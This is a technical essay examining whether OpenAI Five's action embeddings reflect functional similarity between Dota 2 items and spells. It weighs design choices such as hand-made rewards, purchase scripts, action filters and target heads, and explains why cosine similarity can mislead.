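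Learning to predict the next state gives similar vectors to actions with similar effects, while training for reward gives similar vectors to actions that earn reward in the same situations. *Towards Modern Card Games with Large-Scale Action Spaces Through Action Representation* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2022) used next-state prediction in Axie Infinity, a card game in which a player chooses among about 23 million sequences of cards. A network played random cards and learned vectors for the sequences by predicting the next state. To choose a move, the agent proposed a point in the space of vectors and considered only the sequences nearest to it. It won 50% of its games overall, compared with 45% for DouZero, an existing method that evaluates every available sequence, but it failed to beat DouZero with two of the six teams of cards tested. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the more varied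 strategies those teams allow, which leave the sequences that earn high rewards far apart in the space. If those sequences earned reward in the same situations, training for reward would have tended to push their vectors together.

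## How much of the structure did the designers supply?

OpenAI Five was trained without labels indicating that a Magic Wand works like a Magic Stick, and nothing in its training objective rewarded similar vectors. Raiman and colleagues correctly describe the parts of the network they examined as "not explicitly supervised" to hold the information they were looking for. The objective had terms for choosing better actions, predicting future reward and keeping the choice of actions varied. Berner and colleagues add that the network also learned to predict which team would win, and that this prediction adjusted the rest of the agent with a very small weight. That is ordinary supervised learning, but the labels were game results, which didn't indicate whether any two items work alike.

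The agent may have had human help in finding the similarities, although OpenAI's descriptions can suggest otherwise. In a June 2018 post, OpenAI wrote that the agent used "no human data", but also explained how engineers had hard-coded which items the heroes buy. Berner and colleagues write in one appendix that the agent trained without any human gameplay data, but in a footnote to another they write that the training games used statistics on what people buy.

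Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, made a similar complaint about AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind reported had mastered Go "without human knowledge". Marcus attributes a system's abilities to its built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. AlphaGo Zero's programmers had supplied its method of searching through future moves and a way to exploit the symmetries of the board. Marcus argues that DeepMind's earlier system for Atari games was closer to a blank slate because it started with little more than the pixels on the screen, the score and the joystick moves. An agent can have a great deal of human knowledge built in even without similarity labels, as OpenAI Five did.

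### Named entities

An agent that learns from pixels must first learn that a small picture at the bottom of the screen is an object with a use. Berner and colleagues gave OpenAI Five its objects already identified by name. They did this because they wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every frame would have multiplied the computing they needed.

The designers also described every item in a common format, with its name and 13 numbers, including its charges, its cooldown and whether its owner has switched it on. A stick with ten charges and a wand with ten charges therefore produce nearly the same input before the network has learned anything about either name. Since training moves an action's embedding along the hidden state, similar inputs tend to change the embeddings in similar ways. The format may also help explain why Radiance and Ring of Basilius became similar.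 They share little except that both can be switched on and off, and the format includes an input for that.

### Hand-made rewards

Berner and colleagues wrote the reward function at the start of the project, from their own familiarity with the game. Among other things, it pays a hero for gaining health and mana. Filling an empty mana pool is worth 0.75 points and going from no health to full health is worth 2, but the points for health are not spread evenly. A hero with a fraction x of its full health has a health score of

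(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2

and the reward is twice the change in this score.

Suppose a hero with a maximum of 1,000 health and 500 mana uses a Magic Stick with ten charges, which restores 150 of each. If its health rises from 200 to 350, the score rises from 0.395 to 0.586, which earns 0.38 points. If its health rises from 800 to 950, the same charges earn only 0.15. The mana adds about 0.23 in both cases, provided that the hero has room for it. A wand with ten charges would earn exactly the same. (Training then adjusts these figures for the stage of the game, the enemies' rewards and sharing among teammates.)

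The designers' formula already rewarded healing, and rewarded it most when a hero was nearly dead, so the agent did not have to learn either fact for itself. The formula rewards the use of both items immediately, for the same effect and at the same rate. These are exactly the conditions under which training pushes two embeddings in the same direction.

Damaging spells, including the pair Death Pulse and Scream of Pain, also earn an immediate reward, because enemies lose reward when they lose health, and training subtracts the enemies' average reward from each hero's. But the reward function has no entry for being pushed across the ground, as with Force Staff and Hurricane Pike, or for turning invisible, as with Shadow Blade and Silver Edge. These items could earn reward only through what happened next, such as a kill or an escape. If immediate rewards were the main cause of similarity, Magic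 Stick and Magic Wand would probably become similar sooner than Force Staff and Hurricane Pike. Raiman and colleagues don't discuss the pairs' curves separately.

*IRumAI* (2026) trained an agent for the card game Indian Rummy with potential-based shaping, a way of adding extra rewards that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Removing it lowered the agent's results by up to 4.9 percentage points, so it still affected how well the agent learned. Berner and colleagues modelled their rewards loosely on this method but say that its guarantees don't apply to their rewards. They also believe that training never set the leftover row of 128 numbers to zero because doing so left the shaped reward about the same, even though it won more games.

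### The run that rewarded only winning

In a small-scale experiment, Berner and colleagues trained one agent on wins and losses alone. Because the only reward came at the end of the game, they lengthened the horizon, the period over which future rewards count heavily, from 180 seconds to an hour. The agent learned much more slowly than one with the usual rewards. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, about 50 points above their hand-written program, which it beat consistently, and about 100 below the version that beat OG. Judging from its games, they thought it played less effectively early on but had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end.

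OpenAI had seen something similar in an earlier agent for one-against-one games. With reward only for winning or losing, it trained about ten times more slowly and reached a rating of 70, compared with 90 for the best version. (These ratings come from a different version of the game, so they aren't comparable with the 155.)

Hand-made rewards were therefore not necessary for competent play. Whether they were necessary for similar embeddings is unknown, because OpenAI published no analysis of the embeddings from either run. In a maze experiment, *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) measured the distances between agents' hidden states during training and found that these distances converged most slowly in agents with only sparse rewards. Hidden states are not embeddings, but the result suggests comparing agents of equal skill rather than agents that have trained for equally long. Berner and colleagues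 report that the win-loss run differed from the baseline only in its reward and horizon, so it presumably kept the named entities, the scripts and the filters.

### Scripted purchases

OpenAI Five did not choose which items to buy. A script bought each hero's lasting items in a fixed order and kept the hero supplied with consumable ones, and another rule determined which items the hero kept ready for use. In training, the engineers varied the order by deleting items at random and inserting others drawn from the distribution of items that human players usually buy for that hero.

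This matters because the hidden state contains information about the hero. If two items always belong to the same hero, the pushes that teach the agent to use them share that information. If hero and situation contribute equally, as in the earlier example, the cosine between those pushes is 0.5 even when the agent uses the items in unrelated situations. A script that buys a Magic Stick and later turns it into a Magic Wand gives both items to the same hero. Human custom has the same effect if people tend to buy Force Staffs and Hurricane Pikes for the same heroes.

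The purchasing script explains only part of the similarity, since the game's recipes would link an item to its upgrade even if the agent chose its own purchases. It also can't explain the four pairs of spells, because spells aren't bought. The script may even have made some items' vectors less similar. An agent that chose its own purchases would have had to compare items, and might have learned from this which ones can do the same job.

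The scripts also affected the network's inputs. The agent observed an identifier for each teammate's build and the next item the teammate would buy. If the network looked up that next item in the same table as the items being carried, it would have used the wand's row while the hero still held the stick. That would affect the input embeddings, though probably not the action embeddings that Raiman and colleagues plotted.

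### Filters and target types

The hand-written filters blocked spells that were recharging and actions with no valid target nearby. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) shows how such blocking affects learning, using an example in which four actions are equally likely and the agent takes one. Training lowers the score of each of the other three by an amount proportional to 0.25. If a filter has blocked one of those three, that action's score does not change.

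An action's embedding therefore learns only from situations that pass the action's filter. Orchid Malevolence and Bloodthorn both need an enemy to aim at, so their embeddings learn only from moments when an enemy is close, and those moments have much in common. The same is true of any other item that needs a nearby enemy, whatever the item's effect.

Filters can also keep the agent from learning when an item works, which is part of the item's function. Zabounidis and colleagues trained an agent with filters in Craftax, and it scored 45.6 with them but −0.9 without them. Huang and Ontañón found a smaller drop in a simple strategy game, from 40 to about 17 on the largest map.

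Berner and colleagues also assigned every action to one of six target types, which determine what else the network has to choose:

| Target type | Example |
|---|---|
| No target | Power Treads |
| A point on the map | Move |
| A unit | Attack |
| A point near a unit | Sniper's Shrapnel |
| A teleport destination | Town Portal Scroll |
| A place for a ward, an object that watches part of the map | Observer Ward |

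Separate output layers, called heads, make these choices, and actions of the same type share heads. Judging by how players aim them, the two actions in each of the eleven plotted pairs seem to be of the same type. Town Portal Scroll and Boots of Travel stand out because the designers gave teleports their own head for choosing a unit to teleport to. They feared that a head shared with more common spells would learn too little from the few teleports.

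Sharing a head can make actions behave alike even when they have different purposes. OpenAI (2018), describing an August 2018 match, reports that moving and placing wards once shared a head, and that the agent often dropped wards in the direction it seemed to be walking. The engineers suspected that the head was mostly devoted to movement, so they split it into two copies that could learn separately.

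Would a shared head also make the embeddings similar? It could if the network uses one embedding table both to score actions and to choose targets, which OpenAI's diagram from that month leaves open. If it does, learning to aim could add a common vector t to the embedding of every action that targets a unit. Suppose the rest of each embedding has length u and is perpendicular to t and to the rest of the other embeddings. With t for the length of the common vector, the cosine similarity between any two of these actions is

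t² / (u² + t²)

If t is half of u, the similarity is 0.2, even though the actions are alike only in that the player must select a unit.

The average in Raiman and colleagues' plot stayed near 0.03, which suggests that this effect was limited. If a third of all pairs had gained 0.2 in this way and the others had stayed near zero, the average would have risen to about 0.07. The effect could still have been larger if actions of different types became less similar at the same time.

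### How to separate reward from design

*IRumAI* removed reward shaping and three other features one at a time, and the same approach would work here:

| Change to training | Feature it tests | Result that would implicate the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only wins and losses | Hand-made rewards | Stick and wand are less similar than in an equally skilled agent with the usual rewards |
| Give items to heroes at random | Scripts and human statistics | Items and their upgrades become less similar, but pairs of spells do not |
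| Use separate embedding tables for scoring actions and choosing targets | Target types | Pairs become less similar in the scoring table |

The effect of filters is harder to test by removing them, because the agent could then attempt impossible actions, which would create similarities of their own. A better test would compare pairs of entities that have the same filter but different uses.

*IRumAI* ran each version only once, so small differences could be due to chance. Berner and colleagues trained four identical small agents, whose ratings varied by about 2 points. Nobody knows how much the similarities would vary. These small runs used an eighth of Rerun's batch size and lasted about a week. Some passed version 5,000, by which point the plotted pairs had separated. Runs of this size might be enough to find out, although smaller batches need more versions to reach the same skill.

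A more drastic test would keep the whole design but make the reward meaningless. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) did this with a system that learns to generate programs as training material. Shuffling the rewards among programs in the same batch kept the same set of rewards but broke the link between each program and its reward, and the results were much worse. In Dota 2, one could shuffle the advantages in the same way. Any similarity that still developed between the vectors for the stick and the wand would have to come from the design. But such an agent would never learn to play, so it would rarely meet situations where items matter. Training it on a skilled agent's recorded games would reduce this problem.

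The most direct test would add two items to the game. One would heal exactly as the Magic Wand does, but the player would have to select a hero to heal, and the script would give it only to heroes who never carry a wand. The other would do nothing, but would have the wand's charges, filter, target type and place in the script. If the wand's vector ended up closer to the healing item's, reward would have influenced it more than the design did. The opposite result would mean that the similarity reflects how the designers arranged the items rather than what the items do.

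## Does a high cosine similarity mean that the network treats two entities alike?

The test with an extra healing item would compare cosines, as Raiman and colleagues did. But a high cosine does not by itself mean that a network treats two entities alike. Two networks can match in the probability they give each action in every situation and still have very different cosines for the same pair of actions. Cosine similarity also ignores the lengths of the vectors, which affect behavior. The embeddings (1, 0) and (5, 0) have a cosine of 1, but when the hidden state is (1, 0), their scores are 1 and 5, and a softmax over the two gives the second action a probability of 98%.

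### Same behavior, different cosines

Suppose two actions have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. When the hidden state is (2, 1), they score 2 and 1, and the softmax gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. Adding (3, 3) to both embeddings makes them (4, 3) and (3, 4). The scores rise to 11 and 10 and the probabilities stay the same, but the cosine rises to 0.96.

Adding the same vector c to every embedding leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, for any number of actions and any hidden state h. The addition raises every score by the same amount, c · h, so every exponential in the softmax is multiplied by exp(c · h). This factor cancels when the softmax divides each exponential by their sum.

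The other change rescales the hidden state too. The embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) also have a cosine of 0, and with the hidden state (2, 1) they give scores of 3 and 1. If we multiply the second number in each embedding by 0.1, and have the layer that produces the hidden state multiply its second number by 10, the embeddings become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) and the hidden state becomes (2, 10). The cosine rises to 0.98, but the scores are still 3 and 1. The network still chooses the first action 88% of the time and the second 12%, so it treats the two actions very differently. Multiplying by 10 in the embeddings and 0.1 in the hidden state would give a cosine of −0.98 and the same behavior.

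More generally, the embeddings can be multiplied by any invertible matrix M if the hidden state changes to match:

(M e) · ((M⁻¹)ᵀ h) = e · h

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tested both kinds of change together on a random softmax layer with 10 outputs and 1,000 random hidden states. Across 100 random versions, no probability changed by more than about 0.00000000000003, which is rounding error.

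A change of coordinates M can give two embeddings any cosine between −1 and 1, unless they lie along the same line. Identical embeddings stay identical whatever M is, so they would be solid evidence that the network scores both actions alike. But none of OpenAI Five's plotted pairs had a cosine far above 0.8, and a change of coordinates can raise or lower such values.

Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) pointed out the same freedom in word vectors in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*. Common training objectives allow the word vectors to be multiplied by any invertible matrix M without changing how well the model fits its text, but only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve the cosines. For vectors of d numbers, that leaves d(d + 1)/2 − 1 independent ways to change the cosines without changing the fit. For OpenAI Five's action embeddings, which have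 128 numbers each, the formula gives 8,255. The network's design permits such changes because the step from the LSTM's output to the action scores, as Berner and colleagues describe it, is a linear projection, which can be adjusted to compensate for any M.

This freedom also exists in trained networks with nonlinear layers. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, then multiplied its hidden states by an invertible matrix and adjusted the final layer to compensate. The network's predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two images' hidden states changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbors before and after the change. On average, 72% of the images on either list were on both, which corresponds to replacing about 1.6 of the ten neighbors, fewer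 than Cain's description of about 28% changing suggests. Because Cain chose the matrices, the experiment shows how much cosines can change but doesn't measure the effect of training.

### When the table is also an input

Using the same embedding table for both inputs and outputs can remove this freedom. Suppose an agent's hidden state is just the embedding of its previous action, and it scores each possible next action by the dot product of that action's embedding with the hidden state. The two actions have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the agent has just taken the first. The scores are 2 and 0, so with a softmax it repeats that action 88% of the time. If we multiply the second number in both embeddings by 0.1, the scores become 1.01 and 0.99, and the agent chooses almost evenly. No other weights can compensate, because both vectors in the dot product come from the table. Rotating all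 the embeddings together would change neither the agent's behavior nor the cosines.

In most networks, a trainable layer separates the input embedding from the hidden state. The layer's weights can undo M, and its constant term can undo a common shift. OpenAI Five has such a layer between its inputs and its LSTM (Berner et al.). So even if the agent uses one table for both jobs, the cosines are fixed only where the network uses the vectors directly, with no such layer in between.

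### Two objectives for a recommender system

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that the choice of training objective can determine whether cosine similarities are meaningful. They studied a simple model of the kind used to recommend films. A matrix X records which items each user chose, with a row for each user and a column for each item. The model learns two matrices, A and B, each with one row per item. A user's vector is the sum of the rows of A for the items they chose, and its dot product with an item's row in B predicts the user's interest in that item. The product XABᵀ gives all the predictions at once.

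They compared two objectives, both of which training tries to make as small as possible:

1. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
2. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first term of each objective is the prediction error. The rest penalizes large entries, with weight λ.

In the first objective, A and B appear only as a product. Multiplying a column of A by 10 and dividing the same column of B by 10 leaves the product unchanged, so the error and the penalty stay the same too. But the cosines between the item vectors in B change, so the objective doesn't determine which cosines training produces.

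The second objective penalizes the user vectors and the item vectors separately. Suppose that a user's number and an item's number must multiply to 4, and that the penalty is the sum of their squares. The penalty is 4 + 4 = 8 for 2 × 2, but 1 + 16 = 17 for 1 × 4. Training therefore leads to one particular split, and rotating all the vectors together is the only remaining change that leaves the objective the same.

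The first objective permits absurd cosine similarities. If each item's vector has as many numbers as there are items, one of the best solutions makes all the item vectors perpendicular, so each item is similar only to itself. Another solution makes exactly the same predictions but gives many pairs of items nonzero cosines.

Steck and colleagues tested shorter vectors by simulating 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items. They assigned the items at random to five clusters, gave each item a popularity and each user preferences among the clusters, and trained tables with 50 numbers per item. Ideally, a map of the items' cosines would show five blocks of similar items. Under the first objective, three reasonable ways of rescaling the same solution gave three very different maps. The second objective gave only one map, but they leave open whether its cosines are the best guide to real similarity.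 They compared the maps by eye and did not score how well each one recovered the clusters.

They prove their results only for linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems. OpenAI Five's objective, as described earlier, has no term that penalizes large embeddings, so in that respect it is closer to the first objective than to the second.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) attributes the result to the training objective rather than to cosine similarity itself. Normalizing the vectors after training doesn't help, since cosine similarity already divides by their lengths. Bouhsine instead recommends keeping every item vector at length 1 during training. Rescaling a coordinate would then usually violate this constraint by changing some vector's length.

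Bouhsine's proof that this removes the freedom has a gap. The vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 have length 1 and a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first coordinate by 1.407 and the second by 0.141, both vectors still have length 1, but their cosine is 0.98. With enough items pointing in varied directions, no such rescaling keeps every length at 1. Ruling out every M that changes cosines takes far more vectors, at least 8,256 in 128 dimensions, and Dota 2 has far fewer actions than that. Holding the hidden states at length 1 as well would close the gap, because an agent meets an enormous number of different situations, and each produces a hidden state. Some of Bouhsine's examples normalize both sides, including CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. But Bouhsine concedes that the warning applies to models trained on plain dot products, and OpenAI Five scores its actions that way.

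### Does training pick coordinates arbitrarily?

One can reply that these alternative networks are hypothetical, since nobody multiplied OpenAI Five's embeddings by an unusual matrix. Training started from random numbers and followed the gradient, a process that favors some coordinates over others.

A good mathematical argument supports this. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) studied gradient descent with extremely small steps. It found that, for each number in a hidden layer, training doesn't change the difference between the sum of the squared weights leading into it and the sum of the squared weights leading out. If all the weights start out small, this difference stays near zero.

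In the second example above, the weights leading out of the hidden state's second number are the second entries of the embeddings, 1 and −1, whose squares add to 2. Suppose the squared weights leading in also add to 2. Rescaling changes these sums to 0.02 and 200, and training from small weights could never produce a network this unbalanced. The paper also proves a stronger version for two layers with no nonlinearity between them, like OpenAI Five's projection and its action embeddings. If those layers start small, only rotations remain possible, which don't affect cosines.

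Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights a little at every step, has a similar effect even when the starting weights are unbalanced. In the networks that *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) analyzes, the imbalance then shrinks in proportion to exp(−2λt), where λ is the strength of the decay and t is the training time. About 86% of the imbalance is gone by time 1/λ.

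The balance result does not carry over directly to OpenAI Five, which used the Adam optimizer and steps of ordinary size. Adam also affects whether the embeddings all shift in the same direction. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to the action embeddings add up to zero. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) shows that this fails for word embeddings in language models trained with Adam, because Adam divides each word's update by a number that depends on how common the word is. The vectors then shift in a common direction. Using the same divisor for every word makes the updates add up to zero again.

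OpenAI Five's flat average of about 0.03 is evidence against such a common direction. If the embeddings were otherwise perpendicular and equally long, a common vector only 18% as long as the rest of each embedding would produce that average. Removing it would lower a cosine of 0.60 to about 0.59. In the first example, by contrast, the common vector accounted for nearly all of the 0.96.

The average cosine of about 0 is weaker evidence against a single dominant coordinate. Suppose one coordinate dominates and is positive in half the embeddings and negative in the other half. Any two embeddings from the same half then have a cosine close to 1, and any two from different halves have a cosine close to −1, so the average is still about 0. This pattern would be visible in a histogram of all the cosines but not in their average.

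Yao, Li and Liu (2026) consider the same reply in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They hold that a quantity that can change while the network's function stays the same is a property of the parameters, not of the function. They accept that training produces one specific set of parameters, and that its geometry is a fact about that set. But they think researchers must show that the geometry is stable across training runs with different random starts before attributing it to anything more general. This seems right, because although the mathematics makes it unlikely that OpenAI Five's cosines are arbitrary, they may still depend on the optimizer and the starting weights as well as on the game.

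### Frequency and crowding

Even when training determines the coordinates, cosines can depend on how common an entity is. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) studied BERT, a language model that computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word. They used 5,423 pairs of sentences that share a word, and experts had labeled whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences. For the most common tenth of words, the experts had judged the meaning to be the same in 54% of pairs, but only 25% of pairs had a cosine above 0.8, the researchers' threshold for "same". On another dataset, common words still had lower cosines after Zhou and colleagues controlled for people's ratings of similarity.

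They suspect that the geometry of common words is the cause. For each of 39,621 words, they took ten occurrences and found the smallest ball that contained all ten vectors. More common words tended to have larger balls, with a correlation of 0.62. This explanation can't apply directly to actions in Dota 2, because each action has the same vector in every context.

In an embedding table, cosines probably understate the similarity of rare entities, because their embeddings stay closer to their random starting values. Suppose two embeddings are each the sum of a random starting vector of length 1 and the same learned vector of length L. If the random vectors are perpendicular to each other and to the learned vector, the cosine is L²/(1 + L²). This is 0.9 for two common entities with L = 3 but only 0.2 for two rare ones with L = 0.5, even though the agent has learned the same thing about both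 rare entities.

Crowding is a more drastic problem. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared cosine with 18 other measures on 19 models that turn sentences into vectors. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, one coordinate out of 768 holds 41% of the variance, and two random sentences have an average cosine of 0.996. A pair of near-synonyms could hardly stand out from that. (OpenAI Five's average is far too low for crowding of this kind.)

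Nine of the models were crowded in this way to some degree. For those nine, comparing only the rank order of each vector's coordinates matched human labels better than cosine did. For the other ten, no alternative measure beat cosine by a useful margin. When Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance from the crowded models, cosine's average correlation with the labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42. Removing ten random directions made little difference to the gap between cosine and the other measures. In the models that weren't crowded, removing the top directions made cosine slightly worse, because those directions carried useful information.

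### Strong and weak features

Two entities can also have a high cosine because they share a feature that the network represents strongly, even if they differ in another that matters just as much. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled experiment in which researchers trained a small network to answer two yes-or-no questions about a string of zeros and ones. The easy question depended on a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one required a complicated nonlinear calculation. The network learned to answer both perfectly, even on new strings, but in its last hidden layer the answer to the easy question explained over 50% of the variance and the answer to the hard one only about 5%.

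Part of the reason is that networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned first end up stronger. Training on the hard question first narrowed the gap. A hard feature can also take several forms that no linear transformation converts into one another, which spreads its variance over many directions. The imbalance generally persisted with other optimizers and with weight decay, and similar imbalances appeared in other kinds of network. A feature's frequency in the training data also affected its strength.

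Such imbalances can mislead anyone who compares representations. A network that answered both questions looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, but very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Even the networks trained only on the hard question did not look much like one another.

Suppose that using an item in a game has an easy feature, such as needing an enemy nearby, and a hard one, such as being worth saving for a later fight. Suppose also that the easy feature has ten times the variance of the hard one, as in the experiment. Two items that agree on the easy feature and are opposites on the hard one might have the vectors (√10, 1) and (√10, −1), with a cosine of 9/11, or 0.82. If they agreed on the hard feature and were opposites on the easy one, the cosine would be −0.82. Lampinen and colleagues studied hidden states rather than embeddings, but training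 moves an action's embedding along hidden states, so a feature that dominates the hidden states tends to dominate the embeddings too.

### Better measures

Some alternatives to plain cosine are easy to calculate, and some are immune to the changes of coordinates described above:

| Measure | After adding one vector to all embeddings | After multiplying by M |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | Changes | Changes |
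| Cosine after centering | Same | Changes |
| Rank of the cosine among all pairs | Can change | Can change |
| Correlation between centered scores | Same | Same |
| Action probabilities | Same | Same |

Centering means subtracting the average embedding from every embedding. Suppose three actions have the embeddings (4, 3), (3, 4) and (2, 2). Their average is (3, 3), and subtracting it gives (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), so the cosine similarity of the first two drops from 0.96 to 0. Centering needs a reasonable number of actions, because with only two different embeddings it makes them opposites and their cosine similarity is always −1.

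Ranking a pair's cosine among those of all pairs shows whether it is high for that network. A cosine of 0.6 would be exceptionally high in a table where 99% of pairs are below 0.3, but very low in GPT-2. Ranking can't correct for lopsided coordinates, however, because they change the order of the pairs as well as the values, as they did with the neighbors in Cain's experiment.

Cain suggests whitening the hidden states, which means rescaling and mixing their coordinates so that all of them vary equally and independently. If the embeddings change to match, the cosine between two of them acquires a concrete meaning. It is the correlation between the two actions' scores across situations, provided that the hidden states average zero. One can calculate the same thing without whitening:

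corr(a, b) = e_aᵀ Σ e_b / √( (e_aᵀ Σ e_a)(e_bᵀ Σ e_b) )

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. In the second example, if the original hidden state's two numbers vary equally and independently, the correlation between the two actions' scores is 0. The rescaling multiplies the second number's variance by 100, which exactly offsets the smaller entries in the embeddings, so the correlation is still 0. Centering the embeddings first also removes the effect of a shift common to all of them. Parts of an embedding that never affect a score don't affect the correlation either.

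A high cosine similarity doesn't show what two entities have in common. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) breaks the cosine between two word vectors into contributions from separate axes. The method centers and whitens the word vectors, then rotates them to make the axes as independent as possible. The cosine between "ultraviolet" and "light" was 0.485, of which 0.296 came from a single axis whose top words concern the spectrum. A similar analysis might show whether Force Staff and Hurricane Pike have similar vectors because both push a hero or merely because both need a target. But whitening the embeddings requires many more entities than dimensions. With 128 numbers per embedding and 129 or fewer entities, it would generally give every pair the same cosine.

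The most direct way to tell whether a network treats two entities alike is to compare its outputs for them. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) compared whole tables of word vectors in this way, measuring how much the probabilities predicted from two tables differed over all pairs of words. Tables that differed only by an invertible change of coordinates therefore counted as the same.

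To test whether an agent treats two items alike, one could put a Magic Stick in the hero's inventory in a large set of recorded situations and note the probability that the agent uses it, then do the same with a Magic Wand holding the same number of charges. If the probabilities match in nearly every situation, the agent treats the items alike when deciding whether to use them, whatever the cosine similarity between their embeddings. This test would also work for items that a hero never carries together, but not for spells that belong to different heroes, because changing the hero changes much else about the situation. It also would not show whether similar embeddings caused the match. Testing that would require swapping the embeddings themselves.

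## How strong is the OpenAI Five evidence?

If the cosines in OpenAI Five do reflect how the agent treats its actions, the evidence for functional similarity consists of a plot of eleven pairs and an average. Raiman and colleagues show convincingly that training made the vectors in each of the eleven pairs more similar. Their evidence that function was the reason is much weaker, because they don't compare these pairs with others that are alike in every respect except function.

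### Better than chance

How similar would two action embeddings be by chance? Take two random directions in 128 dimensions, and choose the axes so that the first axis runs along one of them. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the other direction, written as a vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's 128 coordinates add up to 1, and none of the coordinates is special, so each square is 1/128 on average. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

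√(1/128) ≈ 0.09

In 128 dimensions, about 95% of random pairs of vectors have a cosine between −0.17 and 0.17, and only about one in 700,000 is above 0.4. The vertical axis of the study's plot extends to 0.8, which suggests that at least one pair had a cosine near 0.8, too high to arise by chance.

The evidence is also stronger because they fixed the list of pairs in advance, so they couldn't choose pairs to fit the results. If the agent had 100 actions, there would be 4,950 pairs, and the highest cosine among that many random pairs would typically be about 0.3. Someone who looked at the cosines first could pick the top few pairs and then look for something the actions in each pair had in common, which is rarely difficult to find in a game with as many overlapping effects as Dota 2.

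### The wrong comparison

Comparing the embeddings with random vectors is a weak test, though. Training pushes action embeddings along the agent's hidden states, so if the hidden states vary mainly in a few directions, the embeddings will too. Unrelated actions can then have large positive or negative cosines. The table shows how often this happens with random embeddings that vary in fewer dimensions.

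| Dimensions in which embeddings vary | Standard deviation of the cosine | Unrelated pairs above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.09 | about 1 in 700,000 |
| 32 | 0.18 | about 1 in 100 |
| 8 | 0.35 | about 1 in 7 |

The average cosine is 0 in every row, so we can't use OpenAI Five's average of 0.03 to tell which row is closest to it. The spread of the cosines among all trained pairs would help, but Raiman and colleagues don't report it. Without it, we can't tell whether a cosine of 0.4 was unusual for this agent.

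The spread matters more because they plot only "a subset of these pairings", without saying how long the full list was or how they chose the subset. In the eight-dimensional case, a list of 80 unrelated pairs would contain about eleven with cosines above 0.4, enough to fill the plot. That is an extreme case, and they do say that the listed pairs had high similarity, but not how high or whether there were exceptions.

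They also don't plot any pair that they expected to be dissimilar, such as Magic Wand and Town Portal Scroll. The only substitute for such pairs is the average cosine, which is hard to interpret. If 100 starting vectors were independent and centered on zero, the average cosine between them would almost certainly be within 0.004 of zero. The average at version 0 is 0.03, so either the starting vectors shared a slight common direction, the average covers only a handful of pairs, or the figure is very rough.

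### Easy pairs and hard pairs

Five of the plotted pairs consist of an item and its upgrade. The recipes could have changed between versions of the game, so they are worth checking for version 7.21d, which Berner and colleagues used for the match against OG and for Rerun.

The Medallion of Courage was part of the Solar Crest and made up 1,175 of its 3,875 gold cost, according to the Dota 2 Wiki's *Version 7.20*. The crest's ability gives an ally 12 armor, 70 attack speed and 10% movement speed, or takes the same amounts from an enemy, so it does what the medallion does and more. The Force Staff was part of the Hurricane Pike in version 6.87, according to the official Dota 2 site, and in the recent version that the Dota 2 Wiki describes, so it presumably was in the versions between them.

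The Magic Wand likewise contains the Magic Stick, the Silver Edge contains the Shadow Blade, and the Bloodthorn contains the Orchid Malevolence. *New Ranked Season Update* (Hades4u, 2019) reproduces Valve's changes for version 7.21, which altered several recipes but none of these. That version also cut the Bloodthorn's cooldown from 18 seconds to 15. The later version 7.21d did not change these recipes either, though it raised the Solar Crest's effect on attack speed from 70 to 80 (*7.21d Gameplay Update*, Hades4u, 2019).

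Each upgrade keeps the active ability of the item inside it, so these five pairs are nearly the same ability under two names. The agent still had to learn that the names go together, because it started with unrelated vectors for them, but it did not have to learn that two different abilities were alike. Similar vectors for the Magic Stick and the Magic Wand are therefore to be expected.

Boots of Travel and Town Portal Scroll also do nearly the same thing, although neither is part of the other. They shared a cooldown until version 7.20, when Valve separated the cooldowns and gave the scroll its own inventory slot, so a hero in 7.21d could have both ready at once.

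Radiance and Ring of Basilius pose a different puzzle, because they have little in common except an on-off switch. Whoever compiled the list may have had the switch in mind. Or someone may have already noticed that the two vectors were close, in which case the list was not entirely fixed in advance.

The four pairs of spells are the harder test. The spells in each pair differ in many details, and because they belong to different heroes, training tends to keep their vectors apart. If their vectors became similar anyway, something about how the agent uses the spells must have outweighed that tendency.

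### Rival explanations

That "something" need not be what the spells do. At least four things could have made the plotted pairs similar:

| Explanation | Pairs it could explain |
|---|---|
| Same ability under two names | The five upgrades and the teleports |
| Same owners | The five upgrades |
| Same moments of use | The spells, the teleports and, to some extent, the upgrades |
| Same way of choosing a target | All eleven |

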